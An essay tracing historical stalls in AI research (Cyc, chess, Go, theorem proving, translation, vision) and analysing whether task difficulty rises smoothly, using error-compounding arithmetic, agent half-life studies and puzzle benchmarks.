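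A programmer can fix that mistake with one more rule, but the next absurd application will need another. Whether this is a barrier depends on how many kinds of situation there are and how often each occurs. Suppose there are a million kinds, each needs its own rule, and the nth most common occurs 1/n times as often as the most common. The first 1,000 rules then cover 52 percent of cases, the first 10,000 cover 68 percent, and the first 100,000 cover 84 percent. Each tenfold increase in rules adds about 16 percentage points, so progress slows sharply but doesn't stop. If the kinds of situation never run out, or if nobody can write rules for some of them, there is a barrier. A few thousand rules about one subject could not show whether progress would slow or stop.

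The expert-system boom ended before anyone found out whether the programs had reached a limit. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, largely because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less money. That collapse is not evidence of a limit in the programs themselves. Over the next few years many expert-system companies failed or turned to other kinds of software. Disappointment with brittle systems that cost a lot to maintain is better evidence of a limit, although rule-based programs remained in use for narrow tasks.

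### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who led the project that the 1985 article announced, had already seen a program stop improving. AM, which he wrote for his doctorate (1976), began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristic rules. By his account, it rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, then ran out of interesting things to do. Running it longer did not help, and adding rules by hand helped only for a while. Few episodes in AI research resemble Dreyfus's treetop so closely, though other researchers could not check the details because Lenat did not publish the code.

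Lenat concluded that programs stalled because they had too little knowledge. In 1984 he began building Cyc, a huge, hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge. Lenat and colleagues argued that it would solve both brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. When people's specialized knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy, and a large collection would let a program do the same. It would also make new knowledge easier to add, because a new fact is often a variation on an old one. If Cyc contained an analogy between treating a disease and fighting a war, and a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could suggest that someone write a medical version of the rule and fill in much of it automatically.

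Lenat expected returns to increase. Past some threshold, he thought, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, and its growth would no longer depend on people writing rules. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

The work was laborious because the knowledge was so obvious that nobody had written it down. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Simple sentences could also be ambiguous. The team found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings could be small compared with a meterstick, the wings of other water birds, or the grebe's other body parts, for example. The intended meaning was that they are small in proportion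 to the grebe's body, by the standards of water birds.

*CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* reports that a person-century of work on Cyc over about a decade produced roughly a million handwritten axioms. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is 120 times as many rules and twice as many person-years as Lenat first estimated, but the expected takeoff did not happen. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

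Papert's theory left open whether each fact takes more work to add as the collection grows. These figures show no sign that it does. The first million axioms were added at about 10,000 per person-year, and the later rules at about 15,000. The comparison is rough, because the two totals may count different things and software may have generated some of the later rules. Progress measured by the number of rules would have looked steady for forty years, but the ability those rules were supposed to produce did not appear.

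The company that took over Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which the system flagged possible insider trading. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. But more than thirty years after the project began, the staff still interviewed specialists for each new customer and entered what they learned, which was the bottleneck Cyc was supposed to remove.

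Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. The experiment had three faults. Its threshold moved, since Lenat also spoke of tens of millions of facts, and a believer can always ask for more. The project was secretive and avoided public benchmarks, so outsiders could not measure small improvements. It also tested only one team's design. Even so, Cyc exceeded its first target for rules a hundredfold and still missed its goal, so its method has probably met a barrier. The barrier is specific to writing common sense by hand, because systems that learn from text now answer the kind of everyday questions Cyc was built for. In Papert's terms, Lenat had treated a Theory Barrier as a People Barrier and hired people to overcome it.

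### Stalled results and cuts in funding

Lighthill predicted that if robot building kept failing, it would lose prestige and then funding. Because he was advising the main source of British research money, his prediction helped bring this about. A later introduction to Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major British program came in 1982. Researchers' own promises had contributed to the reaction. Respected scientists had written to Lighthill in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and a competent chess program looked like a failure compared with such claims.

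Disappointing results led to cuts, as they had in American translation research after a critical review in 1966. With fewer researchers, results came more slowly, which seemed to confirm that the field had stalled. But some cuts had other causes. In 1969 Congress required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct military purpose. The rule was part of a wider political argument over military funding for science, and it pushed the department's research agency toward practical projects. A slowdown that followed such a cut would be weak evidence about the limits of AI.

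Neural networks are the clearest case of lost funding making a stall worse. Around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns, seemed as promising as symbolic AI. Then in 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky proved that single-layer perceptrons can't do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even, without an absurd number of parts. They had no proof that networks with several layers would be sterile, only what they called an "intuitive judgment." According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Rosenblatt lost his funding anyway, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were left. Many of Papert's readers judged all neural networks by the limits of the simplest kind, much as Papert had accused Hubert Dreyfus, a year before the proof, of judging all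 computers by the failure of one algorithm.

More money would not have produced today's systems in the 1970s, because computers were far too slow. But hardly anyone was working on neural networks then, so the lack of progress doesn't show that they had reached a barrier. Cyc is much better evidence about the limits of its method, because Lenat's team worked on it for almost forty years.

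## What became of the four stalled areas

All four fields that Dreyfus called stagnant in 1965 have since advanced far beyond where he saw them stuck. Chess programs advanced by searching, the approach he criticized, on much faster computers. Go, translation and image recognition needed programs that learn from examples, as did most recent progress in mathematics.

### Chess

Greenblatt's program, MacHack, was the first to play in a human chess tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. According to the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005), it earned a rating of 1400 in 1967, the level of a good high-school player. It also beat Dreyfus. Papert suspected that earlier programs had played worse than their designs allowed. They had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors, and MacHack may have been the first with few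 enough bugs for anyone to judge its method. If so, chess had stalled partly because the engineering was unfinished.

The rating comes from a scale devised by Arpad Elo, on which only the difference between two players matters. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 percent. An average club player is rated around 1500.

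*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line, from about 1500 for an early version of MacHack to about 3200 for Deep Rybka 3 in 2011, or some 38 points a year. It attributes the straight line to exponential growth in computer speed, which offset the equally exponential combinatorial explosion. Simon had predicted a computer champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under standard tournament time controls, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

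Researchers have measured how much stronger chess programs get with more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each used. A tenfold increase was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects more direct tests, in which the same program plays with different amounts of computing power. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other. Each extra move of look-ahead added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less after that. Looking one move further ahead requires a computer about six times as fast, so the gain up to 2000 was roughly 77 points per doubling of speed.

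| Measurement | Rating points per doubling of computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess: versions of Belle, rated 1400 to 2000 | About 77, then less |
| Chess: the Deep Blue team's planning estimate | About 60 |
| Chess: 31 programs, 1957–2019 | About 73 |
| Chess: Rybka on twice as many machines | 30 to 60 |
| Go: 104 results since 1990 | About 74 |
| Go: one program with more simulated games | About 100, then less |

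At 73 points per doubling of computing power, going from MacHack's 1400 to 2800, roughly a world champion's rating, takes about 600,000 times as much. Each doubling adds about the same number of points but requires twice as much extra computing power as the one before. Chess therefore fits the view that every further step takes more resources. Progress looked steady because computers improved fast enough to supply the extra power.

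Better programs also helped. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings, but programmers were improving their methods over the same decades, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better methods. They cite a study that found a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. On identical hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

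Chess programs improved without coming to think more like people. MacHack examined only the moves it rated as plausible. In the 1970s the leading programs went back to examining every legal move to a certain depth, which made them play better. Deep Blue reached the championship by counting out possible moves, although Dreyfus had given digital computers little chance in chess because he thought strong play depended on zeroing in on the right part of the board.

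Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. Magnus Carlsen set the human record rating of 2882 in 2014. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the best program's rating as 3558 in July 2020, although ratings from games between programs are not strictly comparable with human ones. Grace knows of no particular upper bound on ratings. Perfect play must set one, but nobody knows how high it is.

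### Go

Dreyfus put Go in the same class as chess, but the search methods that worked for chess worked badly for Go. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a six-move search covers about 330,000 times as many sequences as in chess. The positions where the search stopped were also hard for a program to evaluate. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but a group of Go stones may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether it will survive.

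Go programs did improve before 2006, although slowly. Until 2000, the program that won the annual Ing Cup could play strong teenagers for a prize, with a handicap of extra stones placed on the board before the game. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts the progress at a little under one stone a year, but it came in jumps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not change during another three years, when an observer who saw only that period would have reported a barrier. At a stone a year, a program that needed 13 stones would have taken 13 years to match the teenagers, who were weaker than professionals. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

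The slow period ended with Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts how many it wins. It needs no formula for the worth of a group of stones, because the final score settles that. The program then has to decide which moves deserve more simulated games. A common rule is to choose the move with the highest value of

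w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of simulations the move has had, w the number it won, N the total for all moves and c a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and another 5 of 10. With c at 1.4, they score about 0.90 and 1.46, so the program tries the second move again even though it has won a smaller share.

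*The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reports that the new method transformed computer Go, where classical methods had failed for decades. Within six years, programs went from weak to strong amateur level on the full board and reached professional level on a small board. But the new method also had diminishing returns, since doubling the number of simulations added about 100 rating points at first and fewer with each further doubling.

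Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could concentrate on a few good lines of play. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it also used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. They found that computing power explains 49 percent of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88 percent in chess. This difference is consistent with changes of method mattering more in Go, though the Go data are also much noisier.

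Superhuman Go programs still had a weakness. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a leading successor to AlphaGo, and it beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of their games. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group because KataGo responded too late to save it. Human amateurs could learn the trick, but the program itself lost to ordinary amateurs.

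### Theorem proving

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A formula is a theorem of this logic exactly when no combination of true and false values makes its negation true. Programs for the satisfiability problem, called SAT solvers, check whether such a combination exists, so they can prove these theorems. They descend from the fixed procedure Hao Wang used to prove all 52.

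Solvers improved steadily, with some large jumps. A 1994 solver took about 311 seconds on one test problem, and a 1996 solver took 0.02 seconds, but no solver tested in 2008 could solve another of the problems. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that in competitions held between 2007 and 2011, on mostly similar hardware, the time needed for practical and hand-made problems fell by an average of 19 percent a year. It fell by 24 percent on problems that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9 percent on those that had taken less than one. Gains thus tended to shrink as a problem became easier, but researchers could move on to harder ones.

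In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. The early evidence was a proof by Gelernter's geometry machine that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. The proof needed no extra lines in the figure. A reviewer, W. R. Ashby, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that its first announcement was credited to Pappus, around the year 300.

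For decades, computers rarely produced proofs that interested mathematicians. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. Programs of this kind worked best when a problem could be stated in a few short axioms. People also used computers to check long lists of cases, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did for the four-color theorem in 1976, but in those proofs the mathematicians supplied the plan.

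The hard part of many geometry proofs is thinking of an extra point or line to draw. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry added a language model to propose these points and lines, and kept the older method of exact symbolic deduction to work out what followed. It solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. At the 2025 olympiad, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose, enough for a gold medal.

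AI systems were also solving research-level math problems at about the same time. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a problem set from the organization Epoch AI, and its problems can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

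The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch's June 2026 correction dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and earlier models may have lost points for correct answers. But these errors can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, a perfect model would still have scored at least 58 percent on the old set. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, so a model can get full marks without a complete proof.

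A newer and less settled claim concerns proofs. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026. The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) lists a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of geometric objects.

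Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly free of logical errors, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important, and the story of Pappus's proof suggests that someone should. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Experts often take months to review a single paper, so they can hardly have assessed more than a few of the manuscripts by now.

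### Translation

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the American government and included Oettinger, published a critical review that ended most funding for machine translation. The committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful results. It also found no shortage of human translators, which would have been an economic reason to stop even if the research had been going well.

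Work on machine translation continued on a smaller scale with dictionaries and hand-written rules. The US Air Force used a rule-based system called Systran from 1970, and the European Commission adopted it a few years later. Readers could often get the gist of its translations, but people had to edit them for publication. A Canadian system called METEO did much better from 1977, because it translated only weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence. Bar-Hillel had expected machines to be able to translate some texts that contained no sentences like the one about the pen.

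Around 1990 a group at IBM replaced the rules with statistics from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that a translator would render e as f. The program estimated both by counting, so nobody had to write down what the words meant. More text gave better estimates, and later versions translated whole phrases at a time. In the 2000s Google built its translation service on this method.

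Counting words doesn't easily solve Bar-Hillel's problem. Suppose "pen" means a writing instrument 95 times out of 100 and an enclosure the other 5. The odds against the enclosure meaning are then 19 to 1, so a program should choose it only if the surrounding words are more than 19 times as likely to appear with that meaning as with the other. A system that looks at a few neighboring words is unlikely to find such strong evidence in "The box was in the pen."

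Neural networks can use much more of the context. In 2016 Google switched to a network that reads a whole sentence before translating it, and reported that on simple, isolated sentences it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the phrase-based system. A year later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that can relate each word to every other word in the passage. They designed it for translation, and nearly all large language models now use it.

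Language models usually interpret "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's story, but that sentence is no longer much of a test, because textbooks have explained it since 1960 and the models were probably trained on those explanations. Less famous ambiguities make a better test. In 2022, Campolungo and colleagues found that translation systems often chose a word's most common meaning when the sentence called for a rarer one. In 2023, Iyer, Chen and Birch showed that language models, given suitable examples or extra training, could match or beat the best dedicated systems on such sentences in four of five language directions.

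Today's models partly combine Weaver's reliance on context with the knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel insisted on. They use the surrounding words, but they have also learned a good deal about toy boxes from their training text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible.

Winograd schemas test the same ability more carefully. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test and named them after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. A French translator has to make the same choice, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. Grammar does not help, since the two versions differ by a single word. A program that guesses gets half the answers right.

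At the first public contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58 percent correctly. By 2019 researchers had used extra training to bring a language model to 90 percent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, close to the human score. They suspected that models were exploiting accidental word associations, so they built a larger collection, WinoGrande, and filtered out the questions that such associations gave away. On WinoGrande, the best model at the time scored 79 percent and people scored 94. Later models closed most of that gap. In 2022 several of the people who had promoted the challenge, including Marcus, declared it defeated. They had expected that only a program with common sense could pass, but they denied that the result proved machines had common sense.

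Machine translation is still uneven. The 2024 findings of WMT, an annual evaluation, are titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025 the organizers compared 60 systems on harder texts, because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. Large general-purpose models were among the strongest, but quality still drops for languages with little written text to learn from.

### Pattern recognition

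Reading machines gradually overcame their early trouble. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil introduced one that could read many ordinary typefaces aloud to blind people, nearly twenty years after the forecast that such a device was two years away. By the late 1990s, neural networks developed by LeCun and his colleagues were reading over a tenth of the checks written in the United States. Falling computer prices helped, as Papert had said they would, but handwriting also required programs that learned.

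Photographs were much harder, because the same object looks different from every angle and in every light. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, wrote in the early 1960s that people had to tell the machine which features to look for, and that "no current program" could generate its own. They could barely guess how anyone would solve this. Dreyfus considered the problem partly soluble, because a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler generated and evaluated its own features with some success. This program was a small example of the eventual solution, but Dreyfus still considered it rigid enumeration, with none of the flexibility of human perception.

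For the next fifty years, most researchers designed features by hand. The ImageNet contest shows how this ended. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category was not among its first five guesses. The best error rate was 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to about 15 percent, while the runner-up had an error rate of 26 percent. By 2015 the best rate was under 4 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a person who had practiced on the categories.

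LeCun had trained similar networks in 1989, but AlexNet's designers had over a million labeled photographs and two graphics processors fast enough to train on them. The network learned its own features during training, starting with edges and patches of color and combining them into more complex shapes. In Papert's terms, researchers had passed much of the Theory Barrier by 1989 but were then held up by an Economic Barrier for more than twenty years. Anyone who judged the method by its results in 2000 could have thought it had reached its limit.

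Systems now read bad handwriting, describe scenes and find tumors in scans, but their mistakes differ from people's. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. In the 2024 study *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, four leading models averaged 58 percent on tasks people find trivial, such as counting where two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap. Those models are two years old, and newer ones may do much better.

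### What ended the stalls

The dates in the table are approximate, because a stall has no clear beginning or end when progress never completely stops.

| Field | Type of stall | Years stalled | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Poor early programs, then steady gains at rising cost | About 10 (1956–1967) | Better-tested programs and faster computers |
| Go | Small, irregular gains far below professional level | About 35 (1970–2006) | Monte Carlo tree search, then neural networks |
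| Theorem proving | Steady gains in logic, few results of wider interest | About 65 (1960–2024) | Language models, often combined with exact proof checking |
| Translation | Good results only in narrow subjects | About 30 (1960–1990) | Learning from translated texts |
| Pattern recognition | Slow progress on print, little on photographs | About 55 (1957–2012) | Networks that learn features, with more data and computing power |

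This history follows only four fields that Dreyfus judged stagnant, so it can't show how often stalls in AI happen or that they always end. He picked the four because he thought they contained the most important work, and other work of the time went more smoothly. For instance, in 1961 James Slagle's program solved most of the integrals in a first-year calculus exam, and its successors became standard software without a comparable stall.

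These four fields may also have been unusually likely to recover. Games, proofs and translations have goals that are easy to recognize, which attracted researchers for decades and gave learning programs clear feedback. Cyc also stalled, and its own method never recovered. The four recoveries are not independent either, since nearly all of them involved neural networks. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n independent trials. If the four fields count as four trials, the estimated chance that the next stalled field recovers is 83 percent. If they count as two, one for faster search and one for neural networks, it is 75 percent. Neither estimate covers how long the next stall would last. The stalls in these four fields lasted from one decade to more than six.

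Dreyfus and Papert could both claim support from this history. Dreyfus was largely right about the method. Explicit rules worked for translation and vision in narrow cases but not in everyday ones, and the programs that got further learned from examples, as he had said people do. He also believed that the other fields depended on pattern recognition, which holds up well except in chess. AlphaGo's networks recognize promising positions, and AlphaGeometry's language model recognizes where a new line might help.

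But Dreyfus had claimed a barrier for digital computers running any program, and these systems all run on digital computers. Papert was right that the machines were not the barrier and that a thousand or a million times the capacity might change the results, although he expected people to write in much of the knowledge that programs now learn.

An early review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books explains how he could be right about the missing abilities and wrong about computers. The reviewer noticed that "zeroing in" could mean two things. One is the ability to arrange a problem so that the solution comes within reach, which is essential, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine couldn't do it. The other is a certain kind of experience, which a machine might never have but might not need. AlphaGo narrows some 250 legal moves to a few worth examining, and it beat Lee Sedol whether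 or not anything in it resembles his experience of looking at the board.

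## Whether task difficulty rises smoothly or jumps

Armer placed all intelligent tasks on one scale, while Dreyfus sorted them into kinds with gaps in between. Experiments on current AI systems can test the two views, but a gradual change in reliability can easily look like a gap. Because uncorrected errors compound, a system that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time but a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. If it got 99.9 percent of steps right, it would finish the 500-step task 61 percent of the time, so the drop between the two lengths need not mean that the longer task requires an ability the system lacks.

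With accuracy p per step, the longest task a system can finish with probability s has

n = ln s / ln p

steps. For even odds, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent.

The drop looks more abrupt when each increase in difficulty multiplies the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, one more disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
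|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

Adding four discs takes each solver from succeeding about three times in four to almost never, although every move is equally hard. Making a tenth as many errors raises the number of discs at which this drop occurs by about 3.3, and another tenfold reduction would raise it by the same amount again.

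### Errors in long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this arithmetic on a task that takes no planning. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, which had to answer without reasoning first, was still right less than half the time after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though some smaller ones made almost no mistakes on a single turn.

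If accuracy per step were constant, a model that started out nearly perfect wouldn't decline so fast. To look for another cause, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but training models to reason before answering removed this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

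The team also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors are independent, Claude made about one error in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800, which is 99.95 and 99.99 percent accuracy per step. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 could do a task five times as long.

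### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line, is equally likely to fail in every minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

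S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord used results from METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so the formula predicts 80 percent success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord compared his curve with METR's S-shaped curve and thought they fitted about equally well, although his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical test.

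Other agents deviated from the formula in the same direction. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for 80 percent success than for 50 percent, while a constant risk implies 3.1 times. People deviated even more. They succeeded half the time at about an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 0.4 percent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 percent, because he halved the rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

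In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the idea of a constant risk. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the formula

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

in which the risk of failure falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. With k at 1, an agent reaches 99 percent success on tasks about 1/70 as long as its half-life, and with k at 0.6, on tasks about 1/1,160 as long. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent length about 20 times that of the new formula, so nobody knows the right figure.

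Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 45 percent of 40-minute tasks and 25 percent of 160-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, a 45 percent success rate at 40 minutes would imply only 4 percent at 160 minutes. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

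Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk is constant, two runs of a half-hour task both succeed as often as one run of an equally demanding hour-long task. If the risk falls, the single long run succeeds more often, because its second half is safer than a fresh start. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose runs clearly showed a falling risk. For the five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the runs suggested a rising risk. In the later release, this result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. A rising risk could mean that errors lead to more errors, or merely that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. The analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

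None of these curves drops suddenly, but METR's curves are averages over many tasks, and single tasks look quite different. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 percent of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed. Given the overall success rates, that figure would be about 60 percent if the runs were independent. So a given agent consistently completes or consistently fails most tasks, and the average falls smoothly because the proportion it can complete shrinks as tasks get longer.

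### Problems that turn hard at a threshold

Some mathematical problems do have a sharp jump in difficulty. In 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem, a formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables and the value it wants for each, and at least one of the three must have that value. A random clause therefore rules out one-eighth of all combinations of values. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is

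2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

which drops below one when there are more than 5.19 clauses per variable. The chance that a formula has any solution collapses earlier than that, because a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average up. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the threshold at about 4.267 clauses per variable and credits Cheeseman and colleagues (1991) with observing the sudden change. With 1,000 variables, a random formula with 4,000 clauses almost always has a solution and one with 4,500 almost never does.

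Formulas also take the most work to solve near this threshold. A program soon finds a solution when there are few clauses, because many combinations work, and it soon finds contradictions that rule out every combination when there are many clauses. Near the threshold, it has to search much longer to determine whether a solution exists. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), a standard solver working on formulas with 75 variables made the most guesses at about 4.26 clauses per variable.

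This jump only partially supports the idea that hard tasks differ in kind. The rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, and a solver with enough time can still handle the formulas in the middle. But as clauses are gradually added to a formula that starts with few, the work rises steeply, although nothing in the rules indicates that it will. The work then falls again as more clauses are added, which doesn't happen near the speed of light or at the top of a tree.

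These formulas are a good test of language models because those above the threshold are longer than those at it but easier for a solver. If models failed only because of length, they would keep getting worse as the number of clauses grew. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* reports that accuracy dropped significantly on the hard formulas for every model tested, and that only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. High scores on formulas with few clauses can be misleading, because a model that always answers "satisfiable" is right almost every time. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* checks for this with formulas that have few clauses but no solution.

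### The collapse on puzzles

The Apple study that Marcus discussed in June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported an abrupt change in performance on much more familiar problems. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, which involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules. They ran each model 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move.

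In "The Illusion of Thinking", reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this size was around eight discs. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method and the model only had to follow it. The paper concludes that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

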